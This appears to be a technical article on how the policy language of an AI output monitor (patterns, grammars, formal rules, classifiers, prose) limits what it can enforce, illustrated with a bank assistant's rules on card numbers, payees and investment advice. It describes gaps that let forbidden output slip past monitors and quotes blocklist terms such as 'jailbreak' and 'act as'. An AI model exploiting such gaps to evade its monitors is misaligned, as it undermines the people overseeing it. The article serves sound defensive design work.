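# How the choice of policy language shapes what an output monitor can enforce

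## What an output monitor is and how its policy can be written

An output monitor is a program that inspects what an AI system is about to say or do and can allow it, block it or change it. Vendors mostly call these programs guardrails, and researchers also call them guards, filters or safeguards. A bank that offers its customers a language model will usually want one, because even a model trained to behave well can leak somebody's data, and a determined customer can talk it into doing things the bank doesn't want. Every monitor works from a policy, which is a statement of what it should stop. The policy can be written as a list of banned words, a grammar, a logical formula, a few thousand labelled examples or a page of English. This form is called the policy language, and it determines much of what the monitor can enforce.

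The idea is older than language models. Computer security has long relied on the reference monitor, which *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on AI agents, describes as a trusted component that intercepts security-relevant events, cannot be bypassed, and aborts any event that breaks a policy. For example, an operating system refuses to open a file for a program that lacks permission. According to *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), traditional monitoring assumes that the facts a rule refers to are observable and have fixed meanings, but a language model's output is free text that a person or a program has to interpret first.

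### Where a monitor sits and what it can do

Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, part of the documentation for its Foundry platform, lists four places to check a system: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A tool call is a structured request, such as one to move money, that the model issues and other software carries out. Tool calls let a chatbot act as well as talk, which makes it an agent. An output monitor checks the tool calls and the final output. It may also need the user's input and the tool responses as context, but it doesn't check them because they come from outside the model.

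Monitors differ in how much context they get. Some receive the output alone, which is enough to catch a card number in a reply. Others receive the prompt too. The reply "the second one" is harmless if the customer asked which branch opens on Saturdays, and rather less so if the question was which fund to put their savings in. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a checker of this sort as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. (They call it a guard and keep the word "monitor" for programs that watch actions. "Output monitor" covers both.)

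A monitor may also receive the whole trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results so far. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that stores the trace as a graph and links events that may depend on one another. FORGE intercepts each action the agent proposes and checks it against the policy before it has any effect outside the system.

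Giving a monitor more context does not always improve it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) includes a small incident-response agent whose designers deliberately keep raw credentials, reports and the model's own notes from the monitor. Ordinary application code checks whether an approval is valid and passes only the result to the monitor, so the model never supplies the facts that determine whether it may act. A component that turns raw text or actions into such facts is called a labeller, and any monitor with a formal rule depends on one.

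Once a monitor has found something, the mildest response is to flag it and let it pass. Microsoft calls this annotating and offers it for models but not for agents, where anything detected is always blocked. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon Web Services, describes another response, masking, which hides the sensitive part of a message and delivers the rest. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a small language for writing rules about agents, provides four responses: stop the action, ask the user to confirm it, carry out a predefined action, or have the model re-examine what it was about to do.

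Theorists classified monitors by these powers well before there were agents to monitor. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts the history, from truncation automata, which can only halt a program, to edit automata, which can also suppress its actions or insert new ones. The choice matters for a bank because an unnecessary question delays the customer by a few seconds, while an unnecessary block may make them miss a payment due that day. The same checks can also be used to audit old logs, but an audit finds violations too late to prevent them.

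### Policies as sets of forbidden outputs

The simplest exact definition of a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a subset *B* of Σ*, where Σ* is the set of all finite strings over an alphabet Σ. The strings in *B* are forbidden, and all others are permitted.

Actions come in order, so a policy on them must cover sequences. Let *A* be the set of possible actions and *A*\* the set of finite sequences of them. A policy on traces is a set *Bad* of forbidden sequences from *A*\* that meets two conditions. First, *Bad* does not contain the empty sequence, so an agent that has not acted has not violated the policy. Second, if *Bad* contains a sequence *s*, it also contains every longer sequence that begins with *s*, so later actions cannot undo a violation. Requirements of this form are safety properties, whose violations are permanent and always show after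 finitely many actions.

Some sensible requirements are not safety properties. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of an invoice that a company must eventually pay. No finite log can prove a breach, because the payment could still arrive after the log ends. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property.

A monitor for such a set is sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A monitor can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. (Older literature uses a property closely related to permissiveness, called transparency, which requires a monitor to leave valid behaviour unaltered.) An exact monitor is both sound and permissive. Amer and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that whether an exact monitor can exist depends on whether some algorithm can always decide if an output is forbidden.

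Most real monitors fall short, so it is useful to count how often they do. In a hypothetical example, a bank's assistant drafts 10,000 replies in a day, and 100 of them break the policy.

| | Forbidden replies | Permitted replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted replies that the monitor blocks, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of forbidden replies that it passes, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. More than half of the 189 blocks are mistakes, even though both rates look tolerable, because permitted replies far outnumber forbidden ones. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that most blocks are correct.

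A sound monitor would have zero misses where the table has 10. But a day without misses doesn't prove that a monitor is sound, because soundness covers every output the system could produce, not just those it produced that day.

### Three rules for a bank's assistant

Suppose the bank's assistant can answer questions, look up accounts and make payments. The bank gives it three rules:

- R1: never output a payment card number.
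- R2: never send money to a payee the customer has not approved.
- R3: never give personalised investment advice.

R1 concerns form, so a checker can tell whether a reply contains a card number from its characters, without seeing the conversation or understanding what the reply means. The rule has a real counterpart in the standards of the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), the card industry's security body. According to PCI SSC's *How can an entity meet PCI DSS requirements for PAN masking*, screens and reports may show no more than the last four digits and the BIN, the leading digits that identify the issuer, unless there is a documented business reason to show more. R1 has no such exception, so a fraud investigator with management's approval on file would get the same refusal as anyone else. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* recommend keeping unprotected card data away from an AI system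 as well as filtering its output.

R2 concerns history. The call that sends £100 to Bob is identical whether or not the customer approved Bob last week, so a monitor that sees only the call can't judge it. It needs the trace, or at least a trustworthy record of approvals. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar rule, using the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee might have the same name. Their rule has five short parts. Before any transfer, it checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, it asks the user. The difficult part is the check, because other software has to determine who counts as family.

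R3 concerns meaning and is by far the hardest to pin down. The closest legal notion is a personal recommendation. *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, a page in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets four conditions for one. The firm must make the recommendation to someone as an investor or an investor's agent. It must recommend doing something with a particular investment, such as buying, selling or holding it. The firm must either present the investment as suitable for that person or take the person's circumstances into account. Finally, the recommendation must not go exclusively to the public, as a newspaper column would.

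A message can be a recommendation without using any particular words. In the FCA's view, a firm that lists several products and highlights one with "people like you tend to buy this product" has made an implicit recommendation. The message's tone and how a reasonable investor would understand it also matter. A disclaimer may help, but not if the message says that an investment suits the customer's needs. R3 also depends partly on earlier interactions with the customer. If the bank has already asked about a customer's finances, and the customer could reasonably expect it to use the answers, the FCA treats a later recommendation as based on them.

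### The intended policy, the written policy and the verdict

The policy, treated so far as a given set, may be infinite, in which case nobody can list its members. People instead write a rule to express their aim, and a machine applies it. The intended policy is the behaviour people want to prevent or require, whether or not they have managed to write it down. The written policy is the rule as expressed in a policy language. The verdicts are what the monitor returns. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew a similar distinction for AI systems in general, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour.

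R3 shows how far a written policy can differ from the rule it is meant to express. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* explains how a customer such as a bank can keep its assistant off a subject, using investment advice as the example. The bank gets up to 200 characters to define the subject. AWS's sample definition covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing funds or assets to earn returns or reach financial goals, so it includes questions from the bank's customers as well as the assistant's answers, and it has no condition about those customers' circumstances. This is far broader than the FCA's notion of investment advice. A bank willing to explain in general terms how shares differ from bonds could not make an exception for that, because AWS instructs its customers not to write exceptions into a definition.

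The intended policy can also change while the written policy stays the same. A UK regime for "targeted support", a regulated category of help that stops short of full advice, has been in force since 6 April 2026, according to Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap*, a law firm's briefing. The FCA excludes recommendations made under that regime from the definition of a personal recommendation, with some exceptions. A bank that joined the regime might now want its assistant to produce replies that it wanted to block in March, even though the wording of R3 had not changed.

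Some of the gap is deliberate. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, describes how large online platforms divide the work between specialist teams and frontline reviewers. The specialists know what the platform's owners care about and can use that knowledge on edge cases, but they are slow and see very few of these cases. Frontline reviewers must follow black-and-white codes without using discretion. A blunt rule may serve a platform better than a subtle one if thousands of people can apply it more consistently.

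The counts in the table depend on which policy was used to decide that 100 replies were forbidden, so an error rate means little unless its author names that policy. If the monitor allows a reply that breaks the spirit of R3 but not its wording, the decision is correct under the written policy but a miss under the intended one. Past decisions by human moderators are also commonly used as the standard, but *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) warns that agreeing with those decisions is not the same as following the written rules.

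### Five policy languages

AWS's product offers most of the options for writing a policy: exact-match word lists, regular expressions, described topics, trained filters and logical rules. Policy languages fall into five families.

Patterns are the oldest way to write a policy. A word list contains strings to block, and a regular expression describes a format, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. With either, the monitor only compares characters.

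By contrast, a grammar defines which outputs are well formed and excludes all the rest. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, the incident-response agent has a JSON schema (a template for structured data) that limits the model to naming one currently available action and adding a note. Software can apply a grammar while the model is writing by removing, at each step, every token (a word or piece of a word) that could not lead to a valid output.

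Formal specifications are statements in a logic with fixed rules of meaning. They suit policies about actions and their order, such as "no transfer before an approval." Alamdari and colleagues use temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. FORGE uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules for which a verdict can always be computed.

A policy can be defined by labelled examples, without a stated rule. People label outputs as forbidden or permitted, and training fits a classifier to those labels. The classifier scores each new output, and the operator chooses the score at which the monitor steps in.

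Policies in the last family are written in plain prose. A language model receives the policy together with the content and returns a verdict. *LPG* (2026) describes a monitor that takes a numbered list of rules and answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules.

The families overlap. An AWS topic is a prose definition with up to five sample phrases, and FORGE translates English instructions into Datalog. But each family has its supporters, and they disagree on four questions.

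The choice of policy language affects which rules a monitor can enforce exactly. A program can determine whether a reply contains sixteen digits, but it is much less clear that any program could determine whether a reply breaks R3. The choice also affects how closely the written rule matches the behaviour its authors intended. R3 may do better here, since even a perfectly enforced rule about digits does nothing about advice. Finally, the choice affects how well the monitor resists attack. Customers and fraudsters will rephrase, disguise and split up their requests until something gets through, and they will not all probe the same weakness.

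The policy language also affects who can check the policy. A compliance officer can easily read a word list, and perhaps a temporal formula with help, but not the weights of a trained classifier. Amer and colleagues want whoever oversees a guardrail to have the information, time and authority to challenge its outcomes and revise its rules. A customer whose payment the monitor has refused might also want some of that information and authority.

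## The case for word lists and patterns

The case for patterns starts with their simplicity. A bank can ban a product name with one line of configuration, and anyone who reads the line knows what it bans. The same reply always gets the same verdict, and the bank needs no training data or second model. Portkey, which sells software for managing calls to language models, recommends "deterministic" guardrails for exact pattern matches, word counts and data formats, and promises "absolute certainty and minimal latency." That certainty applies only to whether the text matches the pattern, and the bank may still have chosen the wrong pattern.

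A pattern also shows exactly why it fired. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, returns an error that names the pattern, such as `us_ssn` for a US Social Security number. AWS's *GuardrailRegexFilter* lists what AWS can return: the filter's name, the regular expression and the text that matched. A developer can run the expression on that text again and get the same result. (For R1 the matching text is a card number, so the bank has to protect its logs as well.)

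Speed and privacy are probably better reasons to use patterns than price. LiteLLM's filter runs on the operator's own machines and makes no outside calls, so it adds little delay and sends the customer's text nowhere new. Patterns also cost almost nothing to run. For AWS's European sovereign cloud, *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters and regular expressions as free, and trained content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, AWS's billing measure for text. If each of the bank's 10,000 daily replies counted as one unit, using patterns instead of the trained filter would save about €2.60 a day.

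### How a matcher reads text

A matcher usually begins by normalising the text, which means converting variants of the same text to a single form. It might change capitals to lower case, reduce several spaces to one, and replace the full-width digits found in some East Asian text with ordinary ones. Each step discards a distinction that could matter, so Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* lets customers decide for each term whether case counts. In its sample list, "CONFIDENTIAL" must be in capitals, but "jailbreak" matches regardless of case.

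The matcher also has to detect where words begin and end. Otherwise, a ban on `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files, would also block "storm." Zed's *Tool Permissions*, a guide to controlling AI agents in the Zed code editor, recommends the pattern `\brm\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word. LiteLLM matches single words only as whole words but finds phrases anywhere in the text, so a ban on "buy gold" would also catch "buy golden syrup."

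A regular expression builds large patterns from small ones by joining them in sequence, listing them as alternatives or repeating them. Software can turn any regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and character. The automaton reads the text once, taking one step per character, and reports a match when it reaches a state marked as accepting.

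For a list of phrases, each state stands for the beginning of a phrase. Suppose the bank bans "buy shares" and "share price," and a reply contains "buy share price." After "buy share," the first phrase needs an "s," but the next character is a space. The last five letters, "share," also begin the second phrase, so the automaton moves to the state for "share" and continues from there instead of starting again. This is an Aho–Corasick automaton. It takes roughly as many steps to check a reply against 10,000 phrases as against ten.

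Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists for any policy of this kind, because an automaton can always decide whether a text contains a banned phrase. They also point out that such rules can account for some context. For example, the bank could ban "bond" except before "Street", so that customers can still find its Bond Street branch. But an automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which requires a grammar.

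Some software doesn't run regular expressions in a single pass. Cloudera uses Python's regular expressions, and Python's standard library tries one way of matching after another, going back whenever an attempt fails, so a badly chosen pattern can take a very long time even on a short text. Zed uses the syntax of Rust, a programming language whose main pattern library guarantees that matching time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. To guarantee this, the library omits a few features, such as lookahead, which would be the easiest way to write the Bond Street exception.

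### Phrases that arrive in pieces

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a customer could see the first word of a banned phrase before a monitor can detect the whole phrase. Docs.rs' *llm_tokenizer/stop.rs*, open-source code that ends a reply when a chosen phrase appears, solves this problem by holding text back. If the phrase is "Hello world," the code holds "Hello" until more text arrives. If " world" comes next, the customer sees neither word. Text further back than the length of the longest phrase can't be part of a later match, so the code releases it.

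vLLM, a program for running language models, holds back one character fewer than the longest stop phrase. That is just enough, because the next character will either complete the phrase or rule it out. For short phrases the delay is hardly noticeable. However, a pattern that matches "buy," any number of words and then "shares" has no longest match. Once "buy" has appeared, the monitor must hold everything until the reply ends, unless the bank limits the gap. LiteLLM's streaming mode checks each chunk of text as it arrives, and any filter that treated the chunks separately would miss a card number split between two of them.

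vLLM can also prevent a banned word instead of catching it. When the next token would complete the word, vLLM removes that token from the model's choices, so there is nothing to hold back. But it compares tokens, not letters. It covers each word with and without a space in front, while a capitalised version usually has different tokens and needs its own entry.

### The card number rule in full

A first attempt at R1, the ban on card numbers, might be this pattern:

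`\b\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}\b`

Here `\d{4}` means four digits, and `[ -]?` allows a space or hyphen after them. The pattern matches 16-digit card numbers, but also 16-digit order references. A checksum called the Luhn test removes most of the order references. For a 16-digit number, the test doubles every other digit, starting with the first, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

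LiteLLM's documentation gives a sample number for each type of card, and two of them show the test at work:

| | Mastercard sample | Visa sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5425 2334 3010 9903 | 4532 1234 5678 9010 |
| Doubled digits, after subtracting 9s | 1+4+4+6+6+2+9+0 = 32 | 8+6+2+6+1+5+9+2 = 39 |
| Other digits | 4+5+3+4+0+0+9+3 = 28 | 5+2+2+4+6+8+0+0 = 27 |
| Total | 60 (passes) | 66 (fails) |

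The Visa sample has the right form but isn't a valid card number. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one choice of the last digit brings the total to a multiple of 10, so the checksum rejects nine in ten random 16-digit strings. If 200 of the bank's replies in a day quoted a random 16-digit reference, the pattern alone would block all of them, and adding the checksum would cut that to about 20.

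An automaton can do this sum without storing the number, because it needs to track only how many digits it has read and the last digit of the running total. Sixteen positions and ten possible totals give about 160 states, plus some extra ones for separators and for runs of digits that are too long. R1 is therefore a regular rule, so a regular expression for it must exist. One method of writing it is to list the ten ways in which the totals of the two halves can add up to a multiple of 10, then split each half in the same way until only single digits remain. The result contains 160,000 digits, but AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* allows only 500 characters for a custom pattern. The practical solution is to find candidates with a short pattern and do the sum in ordinary code.

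Real card numbers vary in length. LiteLLM's American Express sample has 15 digits, so the pattern above would miss it. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector in its Purview compliance product that covers 14 to 19 digits and skips the numbers that financial institutions reserve for testing. Variable length complicates the checksum, because the digits to double are counted from the right, while an automaton reads from the left, before the length is known. It can keep two totals, one for an odd length and one for an even length. With 19 positions and 100 pairs of totals, that takes about 1,900 states, which a computer can still handle easily.

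Some detectors also look for evidence near the number. Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* describes a rule that reports 85% confidence if a number passes the Luhn test and has a related keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters. Requiring nearby evidence means fewer order references are blocked by mistake, but a reply containing only a card number wouldn't meet the requirement. R1 has no exceptions, so the bank would do better to leave out the requirement and accept some unnecessary blocks.

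A trained filter isn't automatically better here. AWS's machine-learned filter for personal data recognises a card number even when only the last four digits are present. PCI SSC's rules allow a bank to show those digits, and the assistant will often need to write "your card ending 9903." The pattern doesn't match that phrase. But AWS's trained filter and custom patterns both check only text, not the arguments of tool calls. If the assistant put a card number into an email it sent through a tool, neither would catch it, so the bank would have to run its own check there.

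### Where companies use patterns now

Patterns suit card numbers, and many of the passwords that programs use, because these were designed to be recognisable. LiteLLM's documentation includes a pattern for AWS access keys, which begin with `AKIA` followed by 16 capitals or digits, and one for GitHub tokens, which begin with `ghp_` followed by 36 more characters. Very little ordinary text looks like that. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, finds card numbers by "Pattern match and checksum," according to *PII entities supported by Presidio*. OpenAI's *Guardrails* toolkit offers checks for personal data and web addresses and may use Presidio. One of its sample configurations checks a model's outputs for email addresses and phone numbers.

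Commercial guardrails also let customers block terms they choose. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* allows up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, and suggests using them to block offensive language or competitors' names. AWS promises exact matching and maintains a separate list of profanities. Cloudera's sample list includes "act as," presumably to catch users who tell the model to play a different role. If a bank applied that list to its replies, it would block a reply telling a customer that a parent may act as guarantor. LiteLLM recommends its own filter for cases that don't need machine learning, and suggests adding an AI-based guardrail where detecting bias is critical.

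Coding agents use patterns to control actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets users write rules that deny a command, ask the user about it or allow it. It checks the rules in that order, so a broad ban on `aws` commands holds even if a narrower rule allows one of them. A sample settings file from Anthropic lets the agent run a project's style checks but stops it from using `curl`, which fetches data from the internet, or reading `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Anthropic says Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so instructions to the model can't change what Claude Code permits. But the company calls patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile."

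The rules are short, but applying them takes a lot of code. Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts and checks each one. It also strips certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` still applies to `timeout 30 npm test`. This is normalisation again, for commands instead of prose, and it takes far more knowledge of the command language than converting text to lower case. Zed checks chained commands in a similar way. No setting can override its few built-in rules against deleting the whole disk or a user's home directory. Zed also gives users a tool for testing their own rules, because a typo in a deny pattern can block legitimate work.

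### Payees and investment advice

R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees, depends on whether the customer has already approved the payee, which a pattern matched against only the transfer call can't check. The bank could copy the coding agents and ask the customer before every transfer. If a "yes" counts as approval, no money goes to an unapproved payee, but the customer has to confirm the rent every month. Alternatively, the bank could keep a pattern that lists approved payees and update it after each approval. That works, but the difficult part, keeping track of approvals, is then done by the software that updates the list.

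Giving the matcher the whole trace lets it track approvals, but this is practical only for a small number of payees. A small automaton for each payee could record whether an approval has occurred, which works for ten regular payees. But a UK sort code and account number have 14 digits in total, so there are 100 trillion possible payees, and the customer could approve any of them tomorrow. A database is a much better place to record approvals.

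R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, fares worse. LiteLLM has a ready-made keyword category for "Personalized financial advice, investment recommendations," with three severity thresholds, and customers who write their own categories can add exceptions. Suppose the bank's list includes "you should invest." The monitor would block "you should invest only what you can afford to lose," a general warning most banks would be happy to give. It would allow "people like you tend to buy this product," the FCA's example of an implicit recommendation. The bank could add an exception for the first sentence and ban "people like you" for the second. But the new ban would miss "customers in your position often choose this fund," and would block a reply explaining that fraudsters target people like you.

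## The case for grammars that every output must fit

The bank can write a grammar that describes the outputs it will accept and forbids all others, instead of adding to a list of banned phrases. Supporters of grammars apply them while the model is writing, so the model never produces a forbidden output. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, about a company that sells the technique, gives the aim as "making invalid outputs impossible rather than merely detectable."

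Constrained decoding removes invalid tokens at each step, so it produces a valid output in one attempt. The usual alternative is to let the model finish, check the result and try again if it fails. If one output in ten is valid, this takes ten attempts on average, and the customer waits for all of them.

### Regular and context-free grammars

A grammar is a set of replacement rules. This one describes a request to send money, for a customer with three approved payees:

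```
CALL   → {"payee":"NAME","pounds":NUMBER}
NAME   → Alice Ward | Bob Hale | Citywide Gas
NUMBER → 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | NUMBER DIGIT
DIGIT  → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

A string fits the grammar if someone can produce it by starting from CALL and replacing the words in capitals until none remain. `{"payee":"Bob Hale","pounds":40}` fits. A payment to Carol doesn't, and neither does a payment of "forty" pounds. The bank didn't have to anticipate either case to rule it out.

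This grammar is regular in effect, since a regular expression could describe the same strings. A context-free grammar can also describe nesting. For example, the rule `GROUP → ( GROUP ) GROUP | nothing` produces every properly matched arrangement of brackets, however deep. A parser checks such text with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one when it reaches a closing bracket. JSON, a common format for tool calls, needs a context-free grammar because it allows objects inside objects.

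Developers can write a JSON schema instead of writing these rules by hand, and an engine converts it into constraints on the output. Narrow grammars seem to help the model as well as the bank. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared methods on about 100 requests for JSON. Every model did better with a grammar for the particular schema than with a general JSON grammar, which was still better than no grammar.

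### Removing tokens while the model writes

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. Constrained decoding, which *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes as a short loop, intervenes after the scores are computed and before a token is picked.

Suppose the model has written `{"payee":"`. The parser's state now records that a NAME comes next. The engine finds the tokens that could begin a permitted name, which include "Al" and "Bob" but not "Carol". It then builds a mask, a list with one yes-or-no entry per token, and sets the score of every excluded token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The software samples from the remaining tokens, the parser moves forward, and the loop repeats. The engine also blocks the token that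 ends the output until the object is complete.

The result would be the same even if the model had given "Carol" a probability of 99%. However, the software may cut the output off partway through an object if it reaches a length limit, so the payment system still has to reject incomplete calls.

### Why tokens make this difficult

Grammars use symbols such as names and brackets, but a model's tokens don't follow the boundaries between those symbols. "Citywide" might be one token or three, and a single token might contain the quotation mark that closes one field and the comma before the next. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. If the model has written "b" and then "v", the parser's state hasn't changed, because it changes only after a complete operator. The engine therefore also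 uses a lexer, which tracks progress within a word, to determine that "a", "l" or "o" may follow but "x" may not.

For regular grammars, an engine can do most of the work of finding allowed tokens before generation starts. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, treated generation as movement between the states of a finite automaton and built an index of the tokens allowed in each state. To build such an index, the engine runs each token's characters through the automaton from each state. It lists the token under that starting state if the automaton ends in a live state, which *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines as one with a path to an accepting state. During generation, the engine only has to look up the tokens listed for the current state.

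Context-free grammars make the mask harder to compute because the stack can grow to any height. For example, the token `}}` closes two objects, so whether it is valid depends on how many are open. *XGrammar* (2024) introduced an engine that checks most tokens ahead of time and leaves only context-dependent ones, such as `}}`, to check during generation. Engines can also reduce the delay by computing the mask while the model computes its scores.

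How much a grammar slows generation now depends mainly on the engine that enforces it. Geng and colleagues timed a small Llama model on schemas for function calls. It took about 15 milliseconds per token unconstrained, 30 with the engine Outlines and 6 with the engine Guidance, whose project also hosts the benchmark. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it fills in text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that JSON constraints slowed vLLM by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27.

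A fast engine may still enforce the wrong grammar. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through invalid objects in 38 categories and failed to process some schemas in three. Guidance let through invalid objects in only one category but failed to process some schemas in 25. For a monitor, failing to process a schema is much better than letting through invalid objects, because the bank finds out before any customer does. Those results date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since. But checking the finished object with an ordinary validator takes almost no computation, and the check doesn't depend on how the engine handles the schema.

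### A transfer that can only name an approved payee

R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees, suits this method well. Before each request, the bank's software looks up the customer's approved payees and writes them into the NAME rule. The assistant can still chat freely. The XGrammar-2 engine (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets a model write ordinary text until it produces the tag that opens a tool call, then switches to the grammar for that tool. It detects the tags with an Aho–Corasick automaton, the same device that finds banned phrases.

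Rebuilding a grammar for every customer used to be slow, because older engines prepared each one from scratch. Li and colleagues designed an engine for agents whose available tools change from one request to the next. It reuses the parts that two grammars share and prepares some of the other parts only when the model reaches them, which made preparation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines. Two customers' transfer grammars differ only in the list of names, so they should share nearly all their parts.

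The result is sound for R2 as long as the list is right and the model has no other way to send money. Nothing a fraudster tells the assistant can put Carol back into the mask. As with a pattern that lists approved payees, other software has to keep track of approvals. If the customer removes a payee while the model is writing, the mask will be out of date, so the payment system should check the list again before it sends the money.

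### What a fixed grammar leaves out

Suppose the bank wants the same payment reference to appear in both the transfer and the confirmation. If references can be any length, no context-free grammar can require this. A parser for such a grammar stores letters on a stack and retrieves them in reverse order, so "rent" comes back as t, n, e, r. It could check that the second field is the first spelled backwards, but not that the two are the same. If references were limited to 18 lower-case letters, a grammar could list every matching pair, but the list would have about 3 × 10²⁵ entries. Listing does work for payee names, because the bank can write one rule for each. For references, the sensible solution is to have the model write the reference once and let ordinary code copy it.

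Free text is a more serious gap. To answer questions, the assistant needs a schema with a field that accepts any string, and the schema cannot enforce R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, inside that field. An object whose text field contains "people like you tend to buy this product" is valid JSON. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a response can conform to its schema and still be false.

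A strict supporter of grammars would answer that the bank should replace the free-text field with a list of allowed replies. An assistant limited to 300 approved replies could not improvise a recommendation, but it would be little more than a menu. The bank would still have to choose replies that are harmless after any question. Even "Yes" could be a recommendation if a customer had just asked whether to put their savings into a particular fund.

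A grammar can keep some things out of free text, because for any regular pattern there is an automaton that accepts only text without it. But suppose the bank enforces R1, the ban on card numbers, with the 16-digit pattern and checksum. The pattern matches only if the number ends after the sixteenth digit, so the mask does nothing until all sixteen are in the reply. It then removes every token that would end the number. The model has to add another digit or a letter, so the reply satisfies the rule but the customer can still read the card number. If the bank had instead checked the finished message, the same pattern would have blocked it. To keep card numbers out while the model is writing, the bank would have to forbid long runs of digits, including its own order references.

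### How masking distorts the model's choices

The mask tests whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not whether it is likely to. Suppose a customer asks to pay a plumber called Bob Hughes, who isn't on the approved list, although the landlord, Bob Hale, is. The bank has added ASK to the permitted names, which makes the app ask the customer what to do. The model gives "Bob" a 90% probability as its first token and ASK 10%. After "Bob", it gives "Hughes" 99% and "Hale" 1%.

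| Output | Model without a grammar | With masking | Correct conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Hughes (not allowed) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Bob Hale | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| ASK | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so masking doesn't change their probabilities. Once the model has written "Bob", the mask allows only "Hale" next, so the plumber's money goes to the landlord 90% of the time. The last column keeps the model's preferences among the valid outputs. Those outputs have a total probability of 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, so Bob Hale's share is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%.

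*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. Let *P*(*t* | *w*) be the model's probability for token *t* after the text *w*, and let *c*(*wt*) be the probability that the model, sampling without constraints, would complete *wt* into a valid output. The correct probability of *t* is proportional to *P*(*t* | *w*) × *c*(*wt*). Masking in effect replaces *c* with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing *c* exactly is intractable because it depends on every possible continuation.

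Park and colleagues observed this effect in practice. They asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%, because any output that started with 0 had to be 00000.

Checking finished outputs and retrying gives the correct probabilities automatically, though in the plumber's case it would take about nine attempts on average. Checking once and blocking would usually prevent any payment. Masking turns the same mistake into a valid payment to the wrong person without ever violating R2. The bank could reduce the risk by giving each payee a code and listing the codes in the prompt, which would make the model less likely to start a name it can't finish. It could also show the customer the payee's name before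 sending the money.

Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns from each output. After one payment to Bob Hale, it would have recorded that "Bob" leads to a valid name only 1% of the time, and its next attempt would choose ASK with the correct probability of about 92%, but the first customer's payment would already have been made. The method also converges slowly on real grammars. With 2,000 samples per problem, it wrote a correct program 1,588 times on one problem, compared with 12 for masking, but 69 times on another, compared with 363 for masking.

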